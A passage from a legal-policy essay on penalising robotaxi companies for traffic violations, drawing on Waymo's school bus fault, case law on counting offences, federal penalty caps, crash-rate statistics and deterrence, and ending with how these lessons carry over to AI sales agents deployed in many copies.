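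This is persuasive for civil claims and regulatory fines. A regulator could ask whether Waymo tested the August release properly, monitored it well and responded quickly enough, without deciding whether the software intended to drive past a bus. A company would also gain nothing by staying ignorant of what its fleet does. A bill that two US senators introduced in December 2023 takes a similar approach to AI in finance. It would remove the need to prove a guilty mind for certain violations of securities law, but would excuse anyone who had taken reasonable steps to prevent them.

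Serious crimes are different. If a failure of reasonable care were enough to convict engineers or their company of a crime that normally requires purpose, the engineers might remove useful manoeuvres, such as an emergency swerve, for fear that one could go wrong. The conviction would also imply that somebody meant to do wrong when the evidence showed only carelessness. And Ayres and Balkin's presumption goes further than the tort rule they cite for it. Under that rule, the law treats a result as intended if the person knew it was certain or nearly certain, but many foreseeable results are far from certain.

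In a newer proposal, *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) suggest factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for a specific legal purpose. They cite experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and developed strategies of their own. Treating the conduct as intentional would not make the AI a legal person. As the law firm Jones Walker explains, the responsibility would fall on people or organisations, such as the developer or deployer.

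Applied to driving, this could explain the behavior of a car that keeps trying different ways round a police roadblock. It adds less in the school bus case, where the useful evidence is what Waymo's engineers knew in October, even though a car that stops and then moves off may look purposeful. Ordinary law can already take that knowledge into account.

### When a company may choose to break a rule

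There is a serious case for some deliberate violations, because following traffic law to the letter can be dangerous. Other drivers don't expect it, and the drafters of traffic rules could not foresee every situation. *My Car Broke the Law*, a post on the website of the University of Michigan law journal MTLR, gives the example of a car joining a crowded highway where the only safe gap requires it to exceed the speed limit by 1 mph. A car that may never speed might have to brake hard instead, and the driver behind might hit it. Yet if the speeding car crashed, a court could find the manufacturer negligent simply because the car had broken the limit.

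The post recommends writing the exceptions into law. It says the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, asked for views on three cases: mounting the kerb, exceeding the speed limit, and edging through pedestrians. For speeding, the Commission considered matching the tolerance that British police chiefs recommend, 10% of the limit plus 2 mph. A car in a 30 mph zone could then reach 35 mph.

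The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* already includes a general exception. It requires a company to certify that its system is designed to obey traffic law "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of the occupants or other road users. The state has applied almost the same exception to human test drivers, so software does not get special treatment. The wording mentions safety but not saving time or keeping traffic moving.

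The exception plainly covers crossing a double yellow line to avoid a child who has run into the road, provided the other lane is clear. It less clearly covers going round a parked delivery truck, because waiting behind it is usually safe. Chris Ludwick of Waymo told Bindley that traffic rules can conflict, and a long queue could tempt other drivers into worse manoeuvres or delay an ambulance. Some states have settled the conflict themselves. Texas, for instance, lets drivers move left of the centre of the road when an obstruction requires it, as long as they yield to oncoming traffic. Where the law has no such rule, Waymo's argument depends on how long the car would have to wait and what harm that would do.

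The rolling stop falls outside the exception. Tesla allowed it only when no relevant cars, cyclists or pedestrians were nearby, which made it less dangerous but also meant that a complete stop would have endangered nobody. The car gained only a few seconds. Tesla could point out that almost every human driver does the same, but a driver can't get out of a ticket that way. Koopman also objected that the car might not detect someone who stepped out from behind a bush, and that Tesla was adding this risk to software it already knew was imperfect.

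Passing a stopped school bus would be even harder to justify. Many states recognise a necessity defence, which can excuse someone who breaks the law to prevent a greater harm. The Model Penal Code's version is unavailable if the legislature has clearly ruled it out, and is limited for people who carelessly caused the emergency. Clearing the way for a bus is normally courteous, but the stop-arm rule exists to keep cars still while children cross, so an engineer could not reasonably decide in advance that helping the bus along was more important.

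Forethought is most clearly relevant to whether a company can claim it had no time to seek permission. A driver who crosses the line to avoid a child can't ask the DMV first, and that lack of time often excuses the driver. A company that plans an exception months ahead can describe it to regulators, test it and ask for a change in the law. If it releases the exception without doing so, it can't use the same excuse.

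## Whether the law should count one violation or thousands

Tesla's engineers wrote the rolling stop into the software once, and the rule then applied in tens of thousands of cars. A court could count one offence for the company's decision, or one for every stop sign a car rolled through. Most traffic codes set the unit of violation when every car had a driver, and the choice of unit can change the total penalty by a factor of thousands.

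### Offences that follow from one decision

Violations by human drivers are easy to count because each one comes from a new decision or lapse. In *Blockburger v. United States* (1932), a dealer sold drugs to the same buyer twice, and the Supreme Court counted two offences because the second sale came from a fresh impulse. Someone who drives past ten stopped school buses likewise decides, or fails to pay attention, ten times. If ten robotaxis pass ten buses because of one software release, all ten violations may come from a single human decision.

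The closest precedent is *United States v. Universal C. I. T. Credit Corporation* (1952), in which prosecutors charged a company and three of its managers with 32 violations of the Fair Labor Standards Act's rules on minimum wages, overtime and record-keeping, treating different weeks and different employees as separate offences. Each count carried a fine of up to $10,000, so the maximum was $320,000. The trial judge allowed only three counts, one for each section of the Act, and the U.S. Supreme Court agreed, which cut the maximum to $30,000.

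Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that the Act punished a course of conduct, so violations that arose from a "singleness of thought, purpose or action" were a single offence. He gave the example of a manager who wrongly decides that some activity isn't work and needn't be paid. The company commits one offence, no matter how many employees lose wages or for how many weeks. A "wholly distinct" decision to underpay piece workers would be a second offence, even if it affected the same people in the same week.

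This reasoning fits a deliberate trade-off well. If engineers lower the penalty that the software assigns to crossing a double yellow line, the extra crossings all follow from that choice. The reasoning fits the school bus fault less well, because nobody at Waymo is known to have decided that cars should pass stopped buses. A court would have to treat the software release as the decision, or look for a later one.

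The original wage bill made each underpaid employee a separate offence, with a maximum fine of $500. Congress dropped that clause and raised the maximum to $10,000, so prosecutors could no longer multiply the fine by the number of underpaid employees. It also let each employee sue separately for unpaid wages. A single statute can therefore base punishment on the number of decisions a company made and compensation on the number of victims.

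Justice William O. Douglas dissented because the Act referred to "each of his employees" and never mentioned a course of conduct. He thought anyone who wanted a course-of-conduct rule should ask Congress for it.

Three years later, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Bell v. United States* (1955), in which a man had pleaded guilty to taking two women across state lines for prostitution, on the same trip and in the same vehicle. The trial judge had given him two consecutive sentences of two and a half years, one for each woman. The Supreme Court held that he had committed one offence. It reasoned that Congress could have chosen to punish him for each woman but had not clearly done so, and that courts should resolve such doubts against "turning a single transaction into multiple offenses". Three justices disagreed, and Justice Sherman Minton wrote that Congress surely hadn't meant to make things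 easier for someone who transported women "by the bus load". A critic of robotaxi companies could make the same complaint about treating a fleet's repeated violations as one.

*Bell* applies only when a criminal statute leaves unclear what counts as one violation, and traffic rules seldom do. In Austin, passing a stopped school bus that has an enforcement camera is a civil offence with a $300 fine, according to Austin ISD. Each pass is therefore a separate violation.

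The number of violations would be more open to argument if a prosecutor charged a company with reckless endangerment. The Model Penal Code's version covers someone who "recklessly engages in conduct" that may put "another person" in danger of death or serious injury. The company would argue that its "conduct" was a single decision to keep its cars running, while the prosecutor would argue that each child put in danger was "another person" and therefore a separate offense.

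### Statutes that count every call or scan

Some legislatures count each act as a separate violation, so automation can produce enormous totals. In the Ninth Circuit case *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), a seller of weight-loss products had made 1,850,440 prerecorded calls that violated the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. The Act sets minimum damages of $500 per call and doesn't cap the total, so the class of recipients won $925,220,000. They didn't have to prove that ViSalus had been careless, and they couldn't quantify any actual loss.

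Nearly two months after the verdict, the Federal Communications Commission retroactively exempted ViSalus's calls up to October 2015 from the consent rule at issue. This didn't help the company because it had never raised consent as a defence.

ViSalus argued that the total violated its constitutional right to due process, though it didn't dispute that $500 was lawful for one call. The Ninth Circuit held that a total can be unconstitutional even if the amount per violation is not, but only if the total is "wholly disproportioned" to the offence and "obviously unreasonable". The judges took this test from a 1919 case about railroad fares and expected awards to fail it "only very rarely". They told the trial court to consider factors including the total, the persistence of the violations and how culpable the defendant was. They noted that modern technology lets a company incur these damages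 "with the push of a button", which is close to what a fleet operator does when it releases software.

The trial court then avoided the question by ordering the lawyers, in February 2024, to notify class members and process their claims first (Klotz, 2024, *Questions Persist After Ruling Skirts $925M TCPA Award Issue*). If 15% or fewer claimed, ViSalus would owe at most about $139 million and might get the rest back, an outcome the judge thought unlikely to raise a constitutional problem. Klotz, a lawyer at a firm that defends companies, points out that the judge never explained why $139 million would be acceptable.

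The Ninth Circuit applied its test again in August 2024. The claimants in that class action had asked for $91 million, and the trial judge had awarded $8.3 million, using the Supreme Court's limits on punitive damages. The appeals court sent the case back because those limits don't govern damages that a statute fixes, according to Inside Class Actions (2024). A company couldn't use either ruling to predict how much it would owe.

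Illinois had a similar dispute over fingerprints. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 allows damages of up to $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. The restaurant chain White Castle had employees scan a finger each time they opened their pay stubs or used a company computer, and one employee sued because the company had not obtained proper consent. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan was a separate violation. White Castle estimated that damages for up to 9,500 current and former employees could exceed $17 billion.

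The majority answered that the wording was clear. It also quoted a federal court's observation that companies would have "little incentive to course correct" if later violations had no legal consequences. But the majority said that trial courts could choose to award less, and it found no sign that the legislature wanted to destroy businesses. It asked the legislature to clarify the law. The dissent would have counted only the first scan.

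The legislature amended the Act in August 2024. If a company repeatedly collects the same biometric identifier from the same person by the same method, that person can now recover damages only once. In *Clay v. Union Pacific*, decided on 1 April 2026, a federal appeals court applied the new limit to cases already in progress, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). The ruling doesn't bind Illinois state courts. Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* reports that Reginald Clay had alleged about 1,500 scans, which came to $7.5 million at $5,000 each. The amendment reduces his maximum for those scans to $5,000. For 9,500 White Castle employees, one recovery of $5,000 each would total $47.5 million, still a serious penalty.

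Illinois thus moved from counting acts to counting victims. This works for fingerprints because each scan belongs to a known person, but it would work badly for cars that illegally pass school buses, because nobody records which children each car endangered.

### The federal vehicle safety penalty

Under the federal vehicle safety statute, 49 U.S.C. 30165, a company that breaks certain duties, such as the duty to report or remedy a defect, commits a separate violation for each vehicle, but the total penalty for a "related series" of violations is capped. The statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, sets the maximums at $21,000 per violation and $105 million per series. Inflation adjustments have raised them to $27,874 and $139,356,994, according to the eCFR's *Civil penalties for violations of specified provisions of Title 49* (2026). The maximums did not rise in 2026 because the White House budget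 office cancelled that year's adjustment after a lapse in government funding left officials without the October 2025 price data they needed (OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*).

Congress and regulators have used other units for other duties. A company that withholds information from an NHTSA investigation can face a penalty for each day it does so. Some fuel-economy violations also count by the day. Under the rules on vehicle theft, a car with several parts that break the standard counts as only one violation.

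### The school bus violations under each rule

The choice of unit greatly changes the calculated penalty in the Waymo school bus case. The table applies four units to the violations of autumn 2025, first using Austin's fine and then the federal maximum. The totals are illustrations, not penalties that Waymo faced. Austin's fine applies to passing a bus, and the federal penalty applies to duties such as recalls, so no authority could simply have chosen a different row or column.

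| What counts as one violation | Number | At $300 each | At $27,874 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each citation that Waymo linked to the fault | 12 | $3,600 | $334,488 |
| The whole episode | 1 | $300 | $27,874 |
| Each vehicle with the faulty software | 3,067 | $920,100 | about $85.5 million |
| Each day of knowing operation | 19 | $5,700 | $529,606 |

The number of days depends on when Waymo learned of the behaviour. The table counts from 30 October, when Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to release the fix, to 17 November, when the last car received it. Waymo's engineers had identified the behaviour earlier in October, but the recall report that NHTSA published gives no exact date. If they had identified it by 1 October, the count would be 48 days, or $14,400 at Austin's rate.

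Counting vehicles gives by far the largest total because it includes cars that never passed a stopped bus. That makes sense for a recall duty, since every car had the fault and needed the remedy, but less sense as a basis for punishing bad driving.

The size of the fine matters as much as how violations are counted. Twelve offences at $300 each cost a company $3,600, much less than one offence at $27,874. A legislature that changed the counting rule without adjusting the fine could easily make matters worse.

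### Acts, decisions and caps

The best reason to count acts is that each one exposes different people to danger. Counting acts also keeps a price on the next violation. A company that has already committed its one offence would otherwise pay nothing more for the second pass, or the hundredth. (How far fines of any size change a company's behaviour is a separate matter.)

The number of violations measures blame less well. Suppose two companies are equally careless in testing the same release, and one installs it in 40 cars and the other in 4,000. If the cars drive similar routes, the second company will commit about 100 times as many violations, even though its engineers made the same mistake. But it had more reason to be careful, because it knew any fault would reach 100 times as many cars. So a larger fleet justifies a larger penalty, but it's hard to believe that the second company is 100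 times as guilty.

Detection distorts the count too, since Austin's bus cameras brought Waymo more tickets than the same driving would have in a city without them.

Traffic fines are unlikely to add up to a ruinous total, which is the usual objection to counting each act as a violation. At $300 per violation, Waymo would have to illegally pass more than three million stopped school buses to owe as much as ViSalus. The total is more likely to be too small for the company to notice. Ruin would become a realistic worry if a legislature set a minimum fine of several thousand dollars per violation and took the count from the company's own logs, which would include violations that no camera or police officer had caught.

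Counting each policy decision as one violation avoids ruinous total fines and keeps the penalty from depending on how many incidents happen to be detected. But the maximum fine must be high enough for the largest fleet, and a judge or regulator must be able to set the amount according to the danger. If an ordinary traffic fine applied to a single offence, Waymo would owe only $300 for the whole autumn. Congress made a similar adjustment when it raised the wage law's maximum from $500 to $10,000.

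A fixed cap protects companies from ruin more crudely, and it favours the biggest. The federal cap takes effect at 5,000 vehicles, after which the company pays nothing extra for each additional car. Waymo's 3,067 affected vehicles were below the cap, so the maximum penalty for a violation involving all of them was $27,874 per car. If a violation involved all 20,000 cars Waymo plans to have by the end of 2027, the cap would reduce the maximum to about $6,968 per car. For the roughly 2.9 million Teslas in NHTSA's investigation of Full Self-Driving, the maximum would be about $48 per car.

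Congress could keep a cap without giving this discount. For medium and heavy trucks that break the federal fuel-efficiency standards, the cap is $51,668 multiplied by the number of vehicles or engines produced that year, so it grows with the manufacturer's output. The federal debt-collection law instead ties its limit for class actions partly to wealth. Damages beyond the claimants' actual losses can't exceed $500,000 or 1% of the collector's net worth, whichever is lower. The 1% limit protects small firms, but the $500,000 ceiling gives large ones the same advantage as the vehicle safety cap does. A legislature that wanted to treat large and small fleets equally would use the percentage alone, or a cap per vehicle.

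### Restarting the count when the company learns of the fault

An intermediate rule would treat all the violations before the company learns of a fault as one, and start a new count when it learns of the fault. *Universal C.I.T.* offers some support, because it treats a distinct managerial decision as the start of a distinct offence. Before October 2025, the violations came from Waymo's decision to release the software. After its engineers had identified the behaviour, they came from a different decision, to keep the cars driving until the fix was ready.

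In its simplest form, the rule would charge one violation for the first period and one for each day of the second. For Waymo that would be 1 + 19 = 20 violations, or $6,000 at Austin's price and $557,480 at the federal maximum. (These are illustrations again.)

If the law counts only days, a company that parks half its fleet pays the same as one that parks none. Counting each car on each day would fix that, because the company would save money with every car it updated or took off the road. If all 3,067 cars had kept the old software for all 19 days, the total would be 58,273 car-days, or about $17.5 million at $300 each. Waymo began updating the cars on 5 November. If it did so at an even pace, the total would be roughly 38,000 car-days and $11.5 million. A legislature would probably want a penalty well below $300 per car-day, though, and might leave out days when schools were closed, including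 the 6 weekend days among the 19.

While testing a fix, a company could stop the count by keeping its cars away from school buses or off the road at school hours. Companies would object that the rule punishes careful testing, but they would be paying for the decision to keep driving in the meantime.

The date of knowledge would be harder to determine. A court would have to decide whose knowledge counts, as in *Bank of New England*. If only actual knowledge restarted the count, a company could benefit from not investigating. It would be simpler to restart the count a set number of days after the company received its first citation or notice of noncompliance for the behaviour, unless prosecutors could prove that it knew sooner. The earliest citation that Waymo linked to the fault was for a violation on 25 September, more than a month before the company approved the fix.

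The rule also needs to define "the same fault" by what the car does on the road. Otherwise, a company could describe each recurrence as a new defect and get another period at the lower rate. Under this definition, the school bus violation on 1 December 2025 would belong with the earlier ones. It would be fair to stop the daily count on 17 November, when the rollout ended, and resume it only when the company learned of the new violation, but without a second grace period. The same definition would link Waymo's June and November freeway recalls.

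## Whether a safer average record should count, and which penalties change behaviour

A count of violations doesn't account for how much driving produced them. Twenty-five illegal passes of a school bus would be a shocking record for one driver but a good one for all the drivers in a city combined. Robotaxi companies therefore want their rates to count under the law, and they have a strong case on crashes.

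### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes a running comparison of its cars' crash rate with that of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates its rate by dividing the crashes it must report to NHTSA, regardless of fault, by those miles. The human rate covers everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on surface streets in the same areas. Waymo weights the human rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises it for injury crashes because NHTSA estimates that 32% of them are never reported to the police.

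On this basis, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They had about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the 58 human drivers would have had. They had 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with an expected 93 for human drivers.

Waymo staff did this work, though they have published the method in peer-reviewed papers and anyone can download the data. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo also compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers and property claims were 88% lower, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with people driving recent models with modern safety features, the reductions were 90% and 86%.

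The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, published a more independent check in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated cars from several companies and excluded the 78% they judged too minor for a reasonable person to have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of the remaining crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers on surface streets in the same urban areas (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

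After adjusting for where Waymo drives, its 64 crashes are still 67% fewer than the roughly 192 that human drivers would have had over the same miles in each city at the local human rate. Without this adjustment, the overall figure could mislead if Waymo did more of its driving in safer cities than people do.

Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles, and one fewer crash would have put it 48% below the human rate. Waymo's newer data cover 21 million miles in Austin and show an injury crash rate 84% below the human rate.

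In San Francisco, the estimated human crash rate depends heavily on the comparison group. Waymo puts it at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS put it at 1.27. Waymo's figure gives more weight to the busiest streets and adds unreported crashes, whereas IIHS used police reports from a much wider area that includes Oakland. Waymo's cars have a much lower injury crash rate than human drivers in both comparisons, by 90% on the company's figures and 76% on the institute's, but both percentages are approximate.

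IIHS also had to rely on Waymo for the mileage figures, because no national rule requires companies to publish them. Teoh and Kidd had previously written a checklist of research methods with Waymo staff. About half the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people could have been injured. Neither comparison covers freeways, and Waymo's cars haven't yet driven enough miles for a separate result on deaths.

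Teoh and colleagues write that beating the human average doesn't by itself make a fleet safe. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". The finding also applies only to Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) included every company that reports crashes to NHTSA, but without mileage data it could compare only types of crash, not crash rates.

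### Why raw counts mislead

In October 2025 NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. An average American driver covers roughly 13,500 miles a year, so the fleet was doing about 148 years of ordinary driving every week. In the first half of 2026 it drove about 3.5 million miles a week, or about 260 years of ordinary driving. A fleet that drives this much will regularly produce alarming videos even if it drives better than almost anyone.

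Human drivers often pass stopped school buses illegally. School Transportation News' *Illegal School Bus Passing Numbers Indicate Decrease, 'Still Too Many'* reports that 101,334 bus drivers, about a quarter of the national total, counted 56,024 illegal passes on one day in the 2025–26 school year. The association of state officials that runs the survey scaled this up to 38.4 million passes a year. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, or about 237 million driver-years, so the average driver would illegally pass a bus about once every six years. A fleet that covers 148 driver-years a week would pass about 24 stopped buses a week if it behaved like the average American driver.

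Outsiders know of about 31 Waymo violations in the 2025–26 school year, 25 in Austin and six in Atlanta. Based on the survey, average human drivers would have committed more than that in two weeks. However, the survey relied on bus drivers in 39 states reporting the passes they saw, while most of the evidence on Waymo comes from one school district with cameras.

Jim Harris, a technology speaker and writer, reached the opposite conclusion in School Transportation News' *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses*. Harris wrote that between mid-August 2025 and 10 February 2026, some 8,000 drivers illegally passed Austin school buses, and Waymo's cars did so 25 times. Greater Austin has 2.1 million vehicles, including just over 100 Waymos. From these figures, Harris calculated one violation for every 263 ordinary vehicles and one for every four Waymos, making Waymo 65 times worse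 per vehicle. But a robotaxi drives far more than a private car, and many of those 2.1 million vehicles never go near an Austin school bus.

Dividing by miles gives a third answer, with Waymo's violation rate about twice that of human drivers. People drove about 9.4 billion miles on surface streets in the Austin urban area in 2024, according to the federal data that IIHS used, or about 4.6 billion in a period as long as Harris's. Waymo drove about 20.5 million miles in Austin in the 18 months to June 2026, or very roughly 6.7 million over the same length of time. The rates are then 1.7 violations per million miles for people and 3.7 for Waymo.

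Even that comparison is uncertain. The human mileage covers the whole urban area, but the cameras are on one district's buses, so the human rate is probably too low. But School Transportation News had earlier reported a little over 7,000 camera violations in a full year. If that figure is right, Waymo's rate was closer to four times the human one.

Nobody can choose between these answers without knowing how often each group of drivers met a stopped bus. Michael Hout, a psychologist at New Mexico State University, has similarly criticised the national survey, arguing that researchers also need to record legal stops, routes and times of day. A fair comparison would divide each group's violations by its encounters with buses that had their signals on, using the same streets, hours and cameras for Waymo and human drivers. It would also report each software release separately and distinguish passes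 with a child in the road from passes on an empty street.

Waymo has the data to calculate a violation rate for its own cars. In January 2026 its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the cars safely handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" and were better than human drivers around buses, according to Education Week. The statement gave no violation rate for either. Austin's cameras could supply the human rate if somebody counted the cars that stopped as well as those that didn't.

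A rate can also be wrong when its numerator and denominator cover different populations. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that reports of incidents involving self-driving cars rose very slightly over time while incidents per mile fell, although neither trend was statistically significant. The paper warns that its incidents came from several jurisdictions but its miles came only from California.

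### What a good average leaves out

Waymo's crash comparison does not count the 25 Austin violations, because none was a crash. It also excludes the 11 closed-lane incidents on freeways in autumn 2026, in which Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, as Rivers notes. A company could break one rule constantly and keep an excellent crash record if other people got out of the way or were lucky.

An average can also hide a bad release. Waymo pools the miles driven by every version of its software, because splitting them would weaken the statistics. The version with the school bus fault was in wide use for about nine weeks and drove roughly 18 million of the 271.3 million miles. If it had caused injury crashes at twice Waymo's usual rate, it would have added about 12 crashes to a total of 182, and Waymo's reported reduction in injury crashes would have fallen from 82% to 81%.

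Risk can also shift between groups while the total falls. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet that halves deaths, but all the remaining deaths are of children at school buses. Waymo's figures could not rule out a milder shift of this kind, because they list pedestrian injuries separately but do not distinguish children from adults.

A good average record also doesn't make the violation hard to avoid. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, calls driving past a bus that is loading children one of the most clear-cut safety violations, and points out that the car can avoid it by waiting until the door has closed and the signals are off. A driver with a clean 30-year record would still get a ticket for it.

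### Where a good record should count

The average matters more when officials are choosing a remedy, because taking safer cars off the road can lead to more injuries. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving for about eight hours each school day. The company was driving about 260,000 miles a week in the city and, by its own figures, human drivers there have 2.73 more injury crashes per million miles than its cars. If Waymo spread its driving evenly through the week and people had driven the lost miles, the pause would have led to about one extra injury crash every six weeks.

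The cars were passing about 1.5 stopped buses a week at the time, and few such passes injure anyone, so Waymo had a reasonable argument for refusing the full pause. But the estimate favours Waymo, because nobody would have driven the empty trips in its place. The estimate also doesn't justify rejecting narrower measures, such as keeping the cars away from known bus stops at pick-up times, which would have taken away far fewer miles of driving.

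Courts also consider a record at sentencing, after deciding that somebody broke the law. Judges are often more lenient with a first offender. The US Sentencing Guidelines, which advise federal judges, use a points system for companies convicted of serious offences. A company starts with five points. Similar misconduct in the recent past adds one or two. An effective compliance programme takes off three, and reporting the offence, cooperating and accepting responsibility can take off up to five more. The suggested fine is one to two times a base amount for a company with five points, 5% to 20% of that amount for one with zero or fewer, and two to four times that amount for one with ten or more.

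Ordinary traffic fines fall outside this system, but a state could borrow from it. Under the guidelines, a company's penalty is lower if it tried to prevent and report offences, and higher if it has committed similar ones before. The good a business does overall does not by itself lower the penalty. Under similar rules, Waymo could get a lower penalty for quickly reporting a fault and releasing a well-tested fix. In a case about its 25th illegal pass of a school bus, the relevant history would be the previous 24, and its low crash rate would matter little.

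### The chance of detection and the size of the fine

A common way to think about deterrence, which the economist Gary Becker set out in 1968, is to multiply the penalty by the chance of having to pay it:

expected penalty = chance of detection × amount

Austin has cameras on every school bus, so a driver who passes one illegally faces an expected penalty close to the full $300. In a district that relied on police to see the offence, the chance of being caught might be one in 100, which would make the expected penalty $3. The fine there would have to be $30,000 to match Austin's expected penalty. Legislatures rarely set traffic fines that high, because they would punish a few drivers severely for something many others did without being caught.

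A driver weighs the expected penalty against a few seconds saved, while a company weighs the total penalty for its fleet against the price of a software fix or the fares it would lose by parking the cars. Waymo's 25 tickets in Austin came to $7,500 even with nearly perfect detection, which is unlikely to have influenced whether it fixed the software or parked the cars. Better detection therefore does little to change a company's behaviour unless the total penalty is also large enough. A regulator with access to the company's logs could detect almost every violation, so it wouldn't need an enormous fine for each one.

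Harris thinks Austin's fine does deter people, because only 1% of drivers who get a ticket offend again. But that rate is not obviously low, since by Harris's own figures only about 0.4% of ordinary vehicles were involved in even one violation in six months. The drivers who got tickets may also meet school buses more often than most. Comparing that 1% with Waymo's 24 repeats is even harder, because Waymo's Austin cars together drove about as much as 1,000 people.

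San Francisco's parking tickets offer more data on how a fleet responds to fines. Waymo received 589 tickets in 2024 and 8,309 from January 2025 to mid-July 2026, while the average fine barely changed. Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026) attributes the increase to Waymo's growth.

Fleet growth explains only part of the increase in tickets. Waymo's Bay Area fleet grew by about half, from more than 800 cars in August 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later, according to Gazetteer SF. At the pace of early 2026, Waymo would receive about 7,500 tickets for the year, 80% more than in 2025. That is about 6.3 tickets per car, up from 5.2. These figures are rough because some of the cars work outside San Francisco.

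Neither outlet gives a fleet size for 2024, but tickets can be compared with mileage instead. Waymo drove 13.5 million miles in San Francisco that year and about 66 million in the Bay Area over the next 18 months. Tickets per million miles nearly tripled, from about 44 to about 120, so extra driving alone doesn't explain the increase in tickets. The cars may have been making more pick-ups per mile on busier streets, or parking officers may have become stricter.

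The fines since January 2025 totaled $957,008, or about 1.4 cents a mile. "The amount of money for a ticket is nothing to Waymo," Koopman said, according to Electrek. The cars received 577 tickets at one address near Fisherman's Wharf, about seven a week, for a weekly total of roughly $830. Waymo knew from each ticket exactly where the problem was, and could presumably have moved its pick-up point by editing a map. But the tickets kept coming, which suggests that the spot was worth more to Waymo than the fines.

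A small fine may even encourage the behaviour it punishes by making it feel like a purchase. In a study published in 2000, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported that late pick-ups increased after Israeli day-care centres began fining parents for them. A company that pays hundreds of tickets at the same kerb may likewise come to treat them as a charge for using it.

### What followed fines, recalls and permit limits

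The table compares what happened after each type of measure in Waymo's case.

| Measure | What followed | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Parking fines in San Francisco | Tickets per mile nearly tripled | Busier pick-up areas, stricter enforcement |
| $300 school bus fines in Austin | Violations continued at about 1.5 a week until the November 2025 update | The fault was hard to find and fix |
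| School bus recall, December 2025 | Fewer tickets in Austin, but more incidents before NHTSA | More driving, more reporting, holidays |
| Freeway recall, June 2026 | 11 closed-lane incidents in six weeks that autumn | Larger fleet, more roadworks |
| California's freeway limit, November 2026 | Waymo stopped freeway driving across the country | Waymo might have paused anyway |

The evidence on the school bus recall is contradictory. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after every car had the update, according to its *Effectiveness of recall remedy for Waymo AVs passing stopped school buses*. In Austin, where cameras covered every bus throughout, the rate fell from 1.5 violations a week to about 0.4 between mid-November and early March, or about 0.5 excluding school holidays. The software changed while Austin's fine stayed the same, so the new software is the likelier reason for the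 fall.

That still doesn't prove the recall process caused the improvement, because the cars had the update before Waymo decided on a recall. Pressure from NHTSA, the school district and reporters may have sped up the fix, or the engineers might have released it just as soon without that pressure.

Permit limits had the most immediate effect because a car barred from the freeway can't drive into a closed lane there, whether or not its software has improved. The limit therefore removes the danger without showing that the company has learned anything. It may also create a stronger incentive than a ticket, because Waymo loses freeway fares every day until it satisfies the DMV, which it hadn't done by early December 2026. The cars' driving after they return to the freeway will be better evidence of the limit's effect than their absence from it.

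A handful of cases from one company can't establish which penalty works best. Officials used different measures against different faults, often combined several, and tended to choose harsher ones after milder ones had failed. Nobody knows what Waymo would have done without these measures. A city could get better evidence by changing one thing at a time. For example, San Francisco could charge more for repeated tickets at a random half of the addresses where Waymo gets the most tickets, and see whether the cars stopped there less often than at the other half.

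## What carries over to AI agents running in many copies

An AI agent is software that carries out tasks, such as booking a trip or selling a product, without a person approving each step. In a hypothetical case, one company develops a model, a second uses it to build an agent that sells subscriptions, and 10,000 retailers use the agent to chat with customers. US law requires online sellers to say clearly that a free trial will turn into a paid subscription. The agent nearly always does, but once in every 100,000 conversations it signs the customer up without mentioning payment, and the retailer later charges that customer $15. At 50 million conversations a day, that makes 500 violations a day, each against a different customer.

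Hardly anyone could notice the pattern. A customer who used the agent every week would encounter the fault about once in 1,900 years, and would probably assume they had missed the small print. An average retailer would have one case every 20 days. If one affected customer in 100 complained to a state attorney general, each state would receive about three complaints a month, mostly about different retailers. A regulator that tested the agent with 10,000 conversations would have about a 10% chance of seeing the fault. It would need about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance.

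The developer and the software company could find all 500 cases in a day's logs if they kept the logs and knew what to search for. But they may have promised the retailers not to store or read customers' conversations.

### What a car has and an agent lacks

Austin's bus cameras could identify Waymo's cars by their license plates. An AI sales agent has no equivalent, so a customer who sees the retailer's logo may not know which company's model wrote the messages, or that a model wrote them at all.

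The retailer also doesn't need a permit to deploy the agent, so no state department can restrict its permit the way California's DMV restricted Waymo's. No federal agency can order a recall of sales agents the way NHTSA can for vehicles.

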